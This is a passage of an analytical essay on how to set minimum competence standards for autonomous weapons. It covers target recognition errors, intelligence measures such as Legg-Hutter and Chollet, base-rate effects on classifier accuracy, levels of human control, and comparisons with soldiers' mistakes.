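Most of the systems described so far leave the choice of target to a person. The developers of Russia's Tyuvik drones, for example, say that the drones strike by themselves only after operators have determined the target (Institute for the Study of War, 2025). A few products are reported to select targets themselves. The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, said that its software could search for a stationary target such as an oil-storage tank, identify it and hit it without a pilot. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, an investigation of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN,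 cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select their own targets. Such reports are not evidence that a weapon chooses its targets well.

CSIS writes that ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on for strike drones, detects several types of object from a kilometre away, including infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks, and steers with a precision of about 90 centimetres. Neither number measures how often the software mistakes a farmer for infantry. The study also claims that AI can see through decoys and camouflage, but it lists inflatable tanks among the things that still confuse recognition software. Ukrainian engineers respond by retraining their models on recent combat data, so a test result for an older version may not apply to the one in use.

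### Competence and luck

The attack that opens the newspaper's report shows why a hit is weak evidence of a good choice of target. Two ordinary drones had failed to reach a warehouse where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding. A pilot called Lipa then locked a Bumblebee onto the building, and the drone lost his signal but kept flying and hit the wall. The guidance worked, but it was unclear whether any Russian soldiers were harmed, and the drone would have hit the building just as accurately if civilians had been sheltering there.

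S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher who works on trusted autonomous systems, wants weapons that are right because they are competent. She starts from a traditional definition of knowledge, in which a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good grounds for believing it. Suppose a soldier sees the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières treating a man and decides from this that the man is a civilian. The man is a civilian, but the charity also treats fighters, so the soldier was right by luck.

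A belief can also be well grounded but true only by luck. In another of Devitt's cases, a tank crew receives a normally reliable data feed showing civilians in front of a target. An enemy has taken over the feed and invented the civilians to stop the crew from firing, but real civilians happen to be walking past. The crew's belief is true, but the feed would have shown civilians even if the street had been empty. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who described the problem in 1963. Devitt considers it relevant to war because enemies have strong reasons to deceive.

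She discusses Robert Nozick's proposal that knowledge has to track the facts, so if the man were not a civilian, the soldier would not believe that he was. Engineers can test a machine for this by repeating the checkpoint scene with a hoe in place of the rifle, which should change the machine's assessment, and then with a different background, which should not. If the assessment changes with the background, the earlier correct answers were partly luck.

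Devitt also uses Ernest Sosa's example of an archer. Sosa calls a shot *apt* only if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. If a gust of wind carries a skilled archer's arrow to the bullseye, the shot is accurate but not apt. Sosa calls apt belief without reflection "animal knowledge", and a fighter pilot who can evade detection but cannot explain how has something like it. Reflective knowledge adds an understanding of where the belief came from and how far to trust it.

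A tester can observe accuracy in a single trial, but must infer competence from many trials under varied conditions, including some in which people try to fool the machine. Devitt thinks that for most weapons "knowing how" matters more than "knowing that", so the evidence should come from behaviour. People could then trust a neural network whose individual decisions nobody can explain, as they trust a thermometer without understanding it.

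The weakness of this position is that reliability depends on how one describes the task. A recognition model might be very reliable at finding people in daylight, less reliable at finding armed people at dusk, and poor at telling a surrendering man from a fighter in rain at dusk. All three descriptions can apply to one decision at the checkpoint, and a manufacturer will prefer the one with the best score. A standard based on Devitt's criteria would have to specify the conditions under which a success counts.

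Reflective knowledge would require the machine to recognise when its own evidence is too weak. Devitt imagines a drone that normally confirms a target by its own camera, a human operator and other surveillance. If it loses contact and has only the camera, it may have to withdraw. For uncertain evidence she turns to Bayesian reasoning, which gives each possibility a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. The checkpoint machine could multiply the starting probability of each explanation by the chance that such a man would hold his rifle overhead, and then rescale the results so that they add up to one. With illustrative numbers:

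| The man is | Probability before | Chance of holding the rifle overhead | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a farmer | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.30 |
| a fighter | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| surrendering | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.65 |

The gesture makes surrender the most likely explanation. But if fighters have started to fake surrender, so that the chance of a fighter making the gesture is 0.20 instead of 0.01, the same calculation gives a 53% probability that the man is a fighter. A computer can do this arithmetic easily, but nobody has measured the chance that a fighter would fake a surrender on this road this week.

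Devitt would let a drone navigate on probabilities like these but would require reflective knowledge, with appropriate human input, before it uses lethal force. She does not say how competent the drone should be before anyone releases it into combat. She cites Phalanx, which operates under narrow conditions, as a weapon that already acts only on knowledge.

Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, from March 2026, compares these weapons with Waymo's driverless cars, which had years of driving data and supervised evaluation behind them and still work only in carefully mapped places. Autonomous weapons have had no equivalent preparation, so nobody has comparable grounds for trusting general-purpose AI with a weapon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said this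 during a dispute with the Pentagon over its use of his company's models, but he was also admitting a limit of his own product.

### Reading intentions

The fighter at the checkpoint differs from the farmer mostly in what he means to do. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to other people and use these to predict their behaviour. In a 2012 chapter on robotic warfare, Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello argued that machines would need this ability when they moved from battlefields without civilians to places where civilians live. Among civilians, the same behaviour can come from different intentions.

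Heller replies that uniforms and white flags usually show whether a person may be attacked, which limits how often a weapon would need theory of mind. But these signs don't help with a man in a plain jacket, and Heller concedes that such cases exist.

Nobody can observe an intention directly, but testers can hire actors and privately tell each one whether to attack, pass through or surrender. The testers then know the right answers and can easily score the machine's predictions. They would still have to infer whether the machine understands what the actors want, because it might have learned only that actors playing attackers walk faster. A real frightened farmer may also behave quite differently from an actor playing one.

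Driverless cars do a limited version of this when they estimate what other drivers are about to do. But people on the road mostly want others to predict them correctly, while a fighter at a checkpoint may be trying to look like a farmer. Large language models can answer many written questions about what a character in a story believes or wants, but the story states the facts that a weapon would have to extract from a distant image. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told the Ukrainian news agency UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that the image-matching software in today's drones does not "understand" a situation as an operator does.

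Even a machine that read intentions well might lack a soldier's knowledge of right and wrong. Devitt retells a story from the writer and former soldier Paul Scharre about a young Afghan girl who herded goats around his sniper team while she reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The team knew what she was doing and did not shoot her, though an autonomous weapon might legally have done so. Devitt concludes that an ethical weapon would need both situational understanding and a knowledge of right and wrong. A moral Turing test tries to measure the latter by comparing a machine's moral answers with a person's. Theory of mind would supply only the understanding, and a machine that had merely become better at reading the girl's intentions would have had stronger grounds to kill her.

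## Why one minimum does not fit every task

After testing a weapon's steering, its recognition of targets and its reading of intentions, officials would still have to decide whether it passes. The simplest way is to combine the results into one score and set the same pass mark for every weapon. Computer scientists have proposed general measures of intelligence that could supply such a score, and the best-known of these illustrates what a single score would leave out.

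### A single score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is any system that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment, μ, is any situation a computer could in principle simulate, from a coin-guessing game to a chess match. It returns a reward according to how well the agent is doing. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and it is never more than 1. Σ adds up these expected rewards over all such environments, of which there are infinitely many, after each is multiplied by a weight, 2^(−K).

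K is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while an irregular string of the same length usually needs a program about as long as the string. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 20 has a weight of less than a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

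Nobody can compute K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run on without producing an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a given program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter accept this and present their formula as a definition rather than a practical test. Testers could estimate the score by running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops this approach further.

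Even a perfect estimate would be a poor guide to weapons, because the score gives so little weight to complex environments. Describing a street with fighters, residents and surrendering soldiers surely takes far more than 100 bits. But even if it took only 100, a weapon that failed completely in that street would lose at most 2^(−100) from its score, less than one part in 10^30. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the general point that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

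Specialised machines score low on a scale of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter note that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a very low score on theirs because it could only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher. By the same reasoning, that program would outscore Phalanx, a naval gun that does its own job well. A minimum score on this scale could therefore rule out Phalanx but allow a versatile machine that shoots surrendering soldiers.

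Legg and Hutter deliberately allow an intelligent agent to fail in particular settings. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note for every "yes" and soon learns to say it each time, but at the thirteenth "yes" the man shoots him. A less intelligent player might have missed the pattern, said "no" and lived. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew. That is a reasonable way to judge a mind, but people who encounter a weapon need it to succeed where they are.

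The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. K is an exponent, so a change of machine that adds ten bits to it makes a weight about a thousand times smaller. Legg and Hutter considered this a small problem because changing the machine changes K by no more than a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, some reference machine brings its score as close to the maximum as desired. Such a machine gives great weight to an environment that permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from the chosen behaviour. A manufacturer who could choose the reference machine could therefore get almost any weapon approved.

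*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. That objection is especially strong for weapons, since an empty sea is not more important than a crowded street just because it takes fewer bits to describe.

### Learning quickly and performing well

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects a universal scale altogether. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person does well at many sports, but no human body could cope on the surface of Venus. He argues that any measure has to specify which tasks it covers and how much each is worth. Within those tasks, he would measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, because developers can produce high skill at any known task by supplying enough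 training data or built-in knowledge. Roughly, each task contributes

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information built into the system before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of a good solution that cannot be derived from the system's starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. Chollet multiplies the result by the value of the task and averages over all tasks.

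Suppose two programs learn to recognise a new enemy uniform with the same accuracy, one from 20 photographs and the other from 20,000. The first scores far higher on Chollet's measure. An army would want to know this, because uniforms and camouflage change and slow retraining gets people killed. But once trained, both programs pose the same risk to a civilian.

Chollet also distinguishes between a learning system and the "skill program" it produces, and counts only the learning system as intelligent. A weapon is a skill program in this sense if its developers stop it from learning before it is approved. His measure would therefore assess the process that trained the weapon, but officials need to know about the weapon itself.

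One part of Chollet's framework does suit a minimum standard. The framework gives each task its own "sufficient skill threshold", above which a program counts as having solved the task, and Chollet admits that the threshold is subjective. He then averages across tasks, which would be a mistake for weapons.

### What an average hides

Suppose a weapon must steer to the chosen point, recognise armed people and recognise surrender. The table shows the share of trials in which each of three imaginary weapons succeeds at each task. The last column is based on the assumption that failures at the three tasks are independent of one another.

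| Weapon | Steering | Armed people | Surrender | Mean | Chance of getting all three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

All three weapons would meet a required mean of 0.85. But out of every 100 soldiers who surrender, weapon A fails to recognise 40 and weapon B fails to recognise 14. A's excellent steering makes its mistakes deadlier, because it is more likely to hit the people it has misjudged.

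A floor of 0.85 for each ability would reject A and approve B. It would also reject C, which is only slightly worse than B at recognising surrender and much better at everything else. This is a fair objection, since any floor will sometimes exclude the better weapon. Multiplying the scores, as in the last column, would rank C first and penalise A for its weakness. But it would still let a manufacturer make up for killing more people who surrender by improving the weapon's steering.

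Whether such an exchange is acceptable depends on whom a failure harms. If a drone misses a tank in an empty field, the attacker has only wasted a drone, and can reasonably accept more misses for a longer range. But a surrendering soldier gains nothing from the longer range. It therefore makes sense to set a separate floor for each ability whose failure could harm protected people, and to average the abilities whose failure harms only the attacker. The floors can differ. Officials might accept 0.80 for steering in open country but require 0.99 for recognising surrender, and all three weapons would then fail.

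Averaging over situations has the same fault as averaging over abilities. If a weapon is right in 99% of 900 desert trials and 60% of 100 town trials, its overall score is 95.1%. With equal numbers of trials in each place, the same weapon would score 79.5%.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the law professor Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini apply this point to comparisons with soldiers. They argue that even if autonomous weapons came to outperform soldiers on average, the weapons would not do better in every situation, because they make different kinds of mistakes. In adversarial tests, where people try to fool the software, recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A soldier would hardly ever make such mistakes, and a good average could conceal them.

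### When 95% accuracy becomes 16%

A weapon can have the same error rates in two places and still be far more dangerous in one of them. Sensitivity is the share of combatants that the weapon's classifier correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of civilians it correctly identifies. The table shows the results for a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity that observes 10,000 people in each of two places.

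| | Half are combatants | 1% are combatants |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants present | 5,000 | 100 |
| Civilians present | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Combatants it calls combatants | 4,750 | 95 |
| Civilians it calls combatants | 250 | 495 |
| Share of its "combatant" calls that are right | 95% | 16% |

In the second location, about five of every six people the classifier calls combatants are civilians. Its error rate is the same in both locations, but the second has so many civilians that the 5% it misclassifies far outnumber the combatants. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy in both. A program that called everyone a civilian would be 99% accurate in the second location, so overall accuracy is a useless measure there.

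If only 1% of 10,000 people are combatants, 95% of the classifier's combatant labels would be correct only if it mislabelled no more than 5 of the 9,900 civilians. Its specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.95%, so that it mislabelled a hundredth as many civilians. A standard that specifies only sensitivity and specificity therefore needs different numbers for a trench line and a market.

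One possible remedy is to require the classifier to identify someone as a combatant twice before an attack. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly identify a civilian as a combatant both times in only 0.25% of cases. It would then confirm about 90 combatants and 25 civilians as targets, so 78% of the people it confirmed would be combatants. But the errors would seldom be independent. If the software mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle, it will probably do so again a second later. A check by a different sensor or a human observer would add more protection than a second image from the same camera.

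Commanders can also raise the proportion of combatants among the people the weapons encounter by sending them only where they expect many combatants. This works as long as commanders know roughly who is there, but their estimate may be badly wrong after an evacuation or on a market day. The enemy can lower the proportion by moving among civilians.

### One model, two scores

Results from 2026 on software tasks show that even a civilian AI model has no single level of ability. These results do not indicate whether a model could identify a combatant.

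METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of the software tasks an AI model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, testers run each model about eight times on each task and fit a curve relating its chance of success to task length. They then choose a level of success and find the task length at which the curve reaches it.

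At 50% success, METR puts the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at no less than 16 hours, about the longest its tasks can reliably measure. But a 50% success rate would be intolerable in a weapon that decides whom to attack. At 80% the horizon is just over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondary account. If a curve through those two points kept its shape, the horizon at 99% would be about four minutes. This extrapolation is very rough, but it shows how much a claim about ability depends on the failure rate one accepts.

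Estimates also depend on the test set-up. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks and testing software in January, its estimates for the 14 models it re-examined shifted, though generally within the earlier margins of error.

A recognition model's performance depends partly on the weapon's camera, aircraft and tracking software. Officials who approve a model on a large drone with a stabilised camera learn little about how well it will work on a cheap quadcopter that shakes in the wind. They need to approve the whole combination and retest it when someone replaces a part.

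A test may also measure a narrower ability than intended. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, a series of puzzle tests, put Chollet's definition into practice, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. A military test could go wrong in the same way if it always used the same few vehicles on the same range.

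### Standards for a task and a setting

Engineers who work on uncrewed vehicles ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to rank machines by autonomy. In the 2000s a working group led by NIST, the American government's measurement and standards institute, developed a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). It describes a system on three scales:

- **Mission complexity** covers such things as how many subtasks and decisions the mission involves.
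- **Environmental difficulty** covers terrain, obstacles, weather and moving objects.
- **Human independence** covers how often, and for how long, an operator has to help.

Phalanx would rate high on independence but fairly low on mission complexity, since it performs one narrow task. A machine guarding a checkpoint might have less independence but a much more complex mission, because it has to deal with people whose intentions are unclear. Averaging the three ratings could give both machines the same score, so the ratings are more useful when kept separate.

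ALFUS describes what a system does and how much help it gets, but a high rating does not mean the system has permission to do it. Someone still has to decide how much independence to allow for a given mission and environment. The environmental scale would need additions to inform that decision, because how hard a field is to drive across is a poor guide to whether civilians are in it.

*Out of the Loop*, by two American military lawyers (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), shows how much the law already depends on setting. It distinguishes a weapon that is unlawful in itself from a lawful weapon used unlawfully. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody could aim it at a lawful target in any of the circumstances for which it is intended. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to use against military targets in cities, but they could lawfully have struck troops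 in open desert.

Schmitt and Thurnher reason the same way about autonomous weapons. Even if a machine cannot tell civilians from combatants at all, forces could lawfully use it to attack a tank formation in remote desert, or launch it from a warship on the high seas far from shipping routes. Using the same machine on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful. A weapon designed to attack people in cities is unlawful from the start unless it can distinguish civilians from combatants.

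In the desert, the standard for distinction can be close to zero because people have made the main judgement beforehand, as with the Mark 46 torpedo. But the weapon must still stay in that part of the desert, so the standard can't be zero for everything.

Proportionality depends on the stage of the war as well as the place. In another of Schmitt and Thurnher's examples, an attack on an enemy command post is expected to kill five civilians. Early in the war it might bring a large military advantage, but once the enemy's forces are in disarray the same attack would bring much less. The expected harm is the same both times, so a weapon could estimate it correctly and still misjudge whether the attack was lawful. American forces already have a method for estimating civilian harm from the weapon's precision and blast, the chance that people are in nearby buildings, and how those buildings are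 constructed. The higher the estimate, the more senior the commander who must approve the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher think a machine could make such estimates, but they expect it to have trouble judging military advantage.

Amoroso and Tamburrini vary the amount of human control instead of the required ability, and they criticise proposals that apply one rule to every weapon. They think the Dutch government's approach, which places human control at the planning stage, is too permissive for a weapon that then spends hours looking for targets among civilians. A rule against all autonomy would forbid missile defences such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, whose use has caused little controversy.

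They propose "bridge rules", each of which states what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and then assigns a level of control. They adapt five levels from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the human and the program do | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses | Everywhere |
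| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Targets that planners have already chosen; people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a human supervises and can abort | Defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere, unless area and time are so limited that the choice is really the operator's |

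Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree on each exception. Under this scheme, no test score could qualify a machine to hunt people at level 4 or 5. Learned decision-making, loitering and swarm coordination all count as reasons for more human control, because they make a machine's behaviour harder to predict. Under a minimum standard of intelligence, by contrast, a machine that became better at learning might be allowed to operate with less human control.

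The two approaches can work together if the level of control determines which judgements the machine makes and the standard sets a minimum for each one. At level 3, a person approves each target, so the machine's errors matter less if the person has time to check. At level 4, the person may be too slow to abort the attack, so the machine's error rate matters almost as much as it would with nobody watching.

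The more categories a standard has, though, the easier it is to abuse. A manufacturer can describe a village as open country, and an army can classify an attack as defensive. A single strict rule would be easier to check. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini cite, also warn that the right level of control may depend on too many circumstances to specify for each use. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default partly addresses this problem by keeping any unlisted use under close human control. A standard of ability could do the same by barring weapons from deciding whom to kill in any setting for which officials had not set a minimum.

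### Outside the approved conditions

All these arrangements depend on the weapon staying in the conditions for which people approved it. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore require that a weapon unable to distinguish civilians be confined to an area without them, by its limited range and endurance or by its programming. They add that it should arguably have a time limit too, since few places are always free of civilians. They also cite the American directive on autonomous weapons, which requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the commander's intended time. If it cannot, it must stop or request an operator's input.

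A time limit is easy to build into a weapon. A geographic limit is harder to enforce when the enemy jams satellite navigation, and neither limit helps if the target moves. Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy loitering munition, can search for radars for up to nine hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that in that time the enemy may drive a mobile radar from an uninhabited place to the neighbourhood of a school. The weapon would still be within its area and time limit, and it would have identified the radar correctly.

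Conditions can also change in ways that the weapon does not normally check. Suppose officials approve the 95% classifier for a valley where half the people are combatants, and then so many refugees arrive that only 1% are. The light, terrain and error rates stay the same, but most of the people the weapon labels as combatants are now civilians.

In this case the weapon could detect a clue, because the share of people it calls combatants has fallen from half in the original valley to about 6%. A program that tracked this share could suspend attacks after a sharp fall. But it would need data on many people to detect the fall reliably, and by then the weapon might have attacked some of them. The safeguard would also fail if the refugees looked unfamiliar and the software mistook more of them for combatants, since those errors would push the share back up. A weapon that may face changing conditions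 therefore needs to pass a test of whether it can detect them, as well as the tests for its original task.

What a weapon should do when it detects an unusual situation depends on its task. A loitering drone can usually hold its fire and fly to a safe place. If Phalanx shut itself down during a missile attack because the radar picture looked unusual, the ship's crew could die, so handing control to a sailor may be safer, even if the sailor is slow. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot ask for help, so it needs an action it can carry out alone.

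People may also choose to use a weapon outside its conditions, for instance when an officer under attack has nothing else available. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's account of control to explain how this reduces the officer's control. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if it would follow from the order in all relevantly similar situations and would not occur without the order. An officer can learn very little from trials in a desert about what will follow from an order in a town.

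Britain's Brimstone missile can search for targets inside a box that its operator has drawn on a map. An early version worked only in this way, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow, so the Royal Air Force had its existing missiles modified to let a person pick out each target with a laser.

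## How high the minimum should be set

A weapon that met a required score of 0.99 for recognising surrender would still miss one surrendering soldier in a hundred. Officials would have to explain why they accept that rate rather than one in fifty or one in a thousand. Many writers base the minimum on how well people do the same task. Lawyers more often ask how sure an attacker must be before striking. Under a more modest proposal, the machine never chooses a target and only has to recognise when to hold its fire.

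### Robots and angry soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of measuring machines against people. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he does not expect a perfectly ethical machine, but he is convinced that autonomous systems can behave more ethically in battle than soldiers can. A robot doesn't get angry or frightened, and it has no life to protect, so it can wait when it is unsure what it is looking at. It may carry better sensors than human eyes, such as radar that works through walls, and it can combine reports from many sources faster than a person could. Arkin also thinks that robots need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already expect. He cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots that work alongside soldiers could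 also report crimes, and knowing this might lead soldiers to commit fewer.

Arkin used a survey of American troops in Iraq, which the US Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006, to show how much room there is for improvement. The survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. The table gives some of the results that Arkin reports separately for soldiers and marines.

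| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

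About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, meaning they had unnecessarily hit or kicked someone or damaged Iraqi property. Seventeen percent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels.

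The military presented these results more favorably. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official called anger a normal reaction and said that the troops who had these thoughts "did not act on them". That may be true of torture, but a tenth of respondents admitted to abuse or damage, a finding that the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* also reports.

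Even so, the survey is little help in setting a minimum. It asked about attitudes, kicks and broken property, but it did not measure how often soldiers shoot the wrong person. It also mostly concerns deliberate misconduct. A robot would avoid much of that because it has no motives, even if it were bad at identifying targets, and it can still kill a man because it mistakes his broom for a rifle. Arkin admits this gap. The "daunting problems" he lists as remaining include software that can tell combatants from noncombatants better than people do, and a way to turn the laws of war into something a machine can reason with.

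Some of the advantages Arkin claims don't depend on autonomy either. A robot under remote control has no life to lose, and soldiers can use better sensors too. The survey therefore supports getting frightened people out of danger as much as it supports taking the decision to kill away from them. Arkin would answer that distance is harmful too, because he worries about "numbed killing" by drone crews who bomb Afghanistan and Iraq from Nevada.

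### Two mistakes that people made

Cummings, the former Navy pilot, would set the minimum above the performance of soldiers. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for Technology and Society, she proposed replacing the demand for meaningful human control with one for "meaningful human certification". Any autonomous weapon that attacks moving or newly discovered targets would have to be proven "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances" at identifying the target, responding to unexpected events and keeping to the rules of engagement. She illustrates the proposal with two mistakes that people made.

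In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the US Air Force dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than twenty people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the officials who reviewed the target did not catch the error.

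This should have been an easy case, because buildings don't move and planners usually have days or weeks to study them. Cummings concludes that humans exercise the most meaningful control over such strikes when senior officials approve the target. The pilot is too busy flying the aircraft and watching for enemy missiles to reconsider their decision. A Tomahawk cruise missile can do the pilot's job, and Cummings says it hits well-mapped buildings much more accurately than a pilot would, so it already meets her standard for that task. But no standard for the weapon would have saved the journalists, because it struck the coordinates people had given it. Preventing their deaths depended on the standard for checking those coordinates.

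The other case was much more uncertain. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone in northern Iraq when they met two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. The pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Somebody on an American radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but a controller talking to the fighters from the same aircraft didn't know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

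Cummings takes this as evidence that people identify targets badly under time pressure. In 2019 she still wanted people to keep the task, because she expected machines to do worse. She described recognition software that failed on a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in unusual poses, such as lying on one side, and pointed out that vehicles often end up like that on a battlefield. But if machines ever proved better, she thinks armies would be obliged to use them.

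The Black Hawk case also makes it hard to choose the baseline that the machine should beat. A machine might have recognised the helicopters if it had sharper vision than the pilots, or if it had the same vision but a direct link to both controllers. If the baseline is the whole chain of people who contributed to the 130 errors, a new radio procedure might beat it without any autonomous weapon.

### Which human the machine has to beat

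The average soldier is the easiest human benchmark to measure, but that average includes the angry troops in the Iraq survey, whom a good army would rest or send home. It would be odd to approve a machine because it did better than a soldier who should not have been on duty. Trained specialists set a higher standard, but they also make mistakes, as the F-15 pilots did.

The law's standard is an imaginary person, the reasonable commander, as Wood (2026) explains in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article for the Texas National Security Review. Under the Rendulic rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, a court must judge a commander by the information reasonably available to him when he acted. The standard therefore depends on where the attacker is. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded man scream, and must not shoot him if he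 is plainly unable to defend himself. The pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench can't hear the man, and the law does not expect the pilot to know he is wounded.

Wood, who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, accepts that a weapon must recognise uniforms about as well as a human combatant in a similar situation, and he thinks machines can already do so. On this reasoning, a drone that hovers ten metres above a trench should meet the standard for an infantryman rather than a pilot, since it has much the same view as the infantryman. The rule seems to favour weapons with poor cameras, because a weapon that sees less is held to a lower standard. Wood would reply that an officer may lawfully give such a weapon fewer missions.

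The reasonable commander is hypothetical, so nobody can measure his error rate directly. Testers could estimate it by showing experienced officers exactly what the weapon's sensors recorded and asking whether they would have attacked. The officers would probably make fewer errors in a quiet room than under fire, so the machine would be held to a higher standard than officers meet in combat.

Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), want researchers to compare machines and soldiers task by task. For each rule of war, researchers would list the mental tasks it requires. They would then measure how well machines and soldiers do those tasks today, estimate how far each could improve, and map the situations in which one does better than the other. Trabucco and Heller complained that nobody had yet made such a comparison systematically.

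The more difficult example comes from Afghanistan. A group of women were cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where fighters had previously attacked American troops. To leave them alone, an attacker had to see that they wore ordinary clothes with no fighters' emblem, were cutting grass rather than digging a position, and were holding sickles rather than rifles. The American soldiers who saw them assumed from the earlier attacks that the group was hostile. The soldiers mistook the women for men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass, and mistook the sickles for guns. They killed one woman and injured four others aged between six and seventeen.

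Trabucco and Heller explain such mistakes with research on perception. Soldiers who expect enemies tend to see them. In one experiment, people holding a gun were more likely to think someone else was holding one. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and doing two things at once also make identification worse. None of this affects machines, so Trabucco and Heller think machines will eventually do better than soldiers in at least some combat situations.

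Some of these biases have mechanical counterparts. Software trained mostly on enemy vehicles, or set to expect many fighters in an area, will also tend to classify what it detects as hostile. If soldiers labelled its training images, it may have learned to classify figures without headscarves as men. Trabucco and Heller cite PatScan, a security scanner that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy. Identifying weapons is much easier in a doorway than in a field, and 95% accuracy is far too low where few people are fighters. Trabucco and Heller concede that machines still have worse judgement than people, and suggest that armies could limit autonomous weapons to categories of target that are unquestionably lawful.

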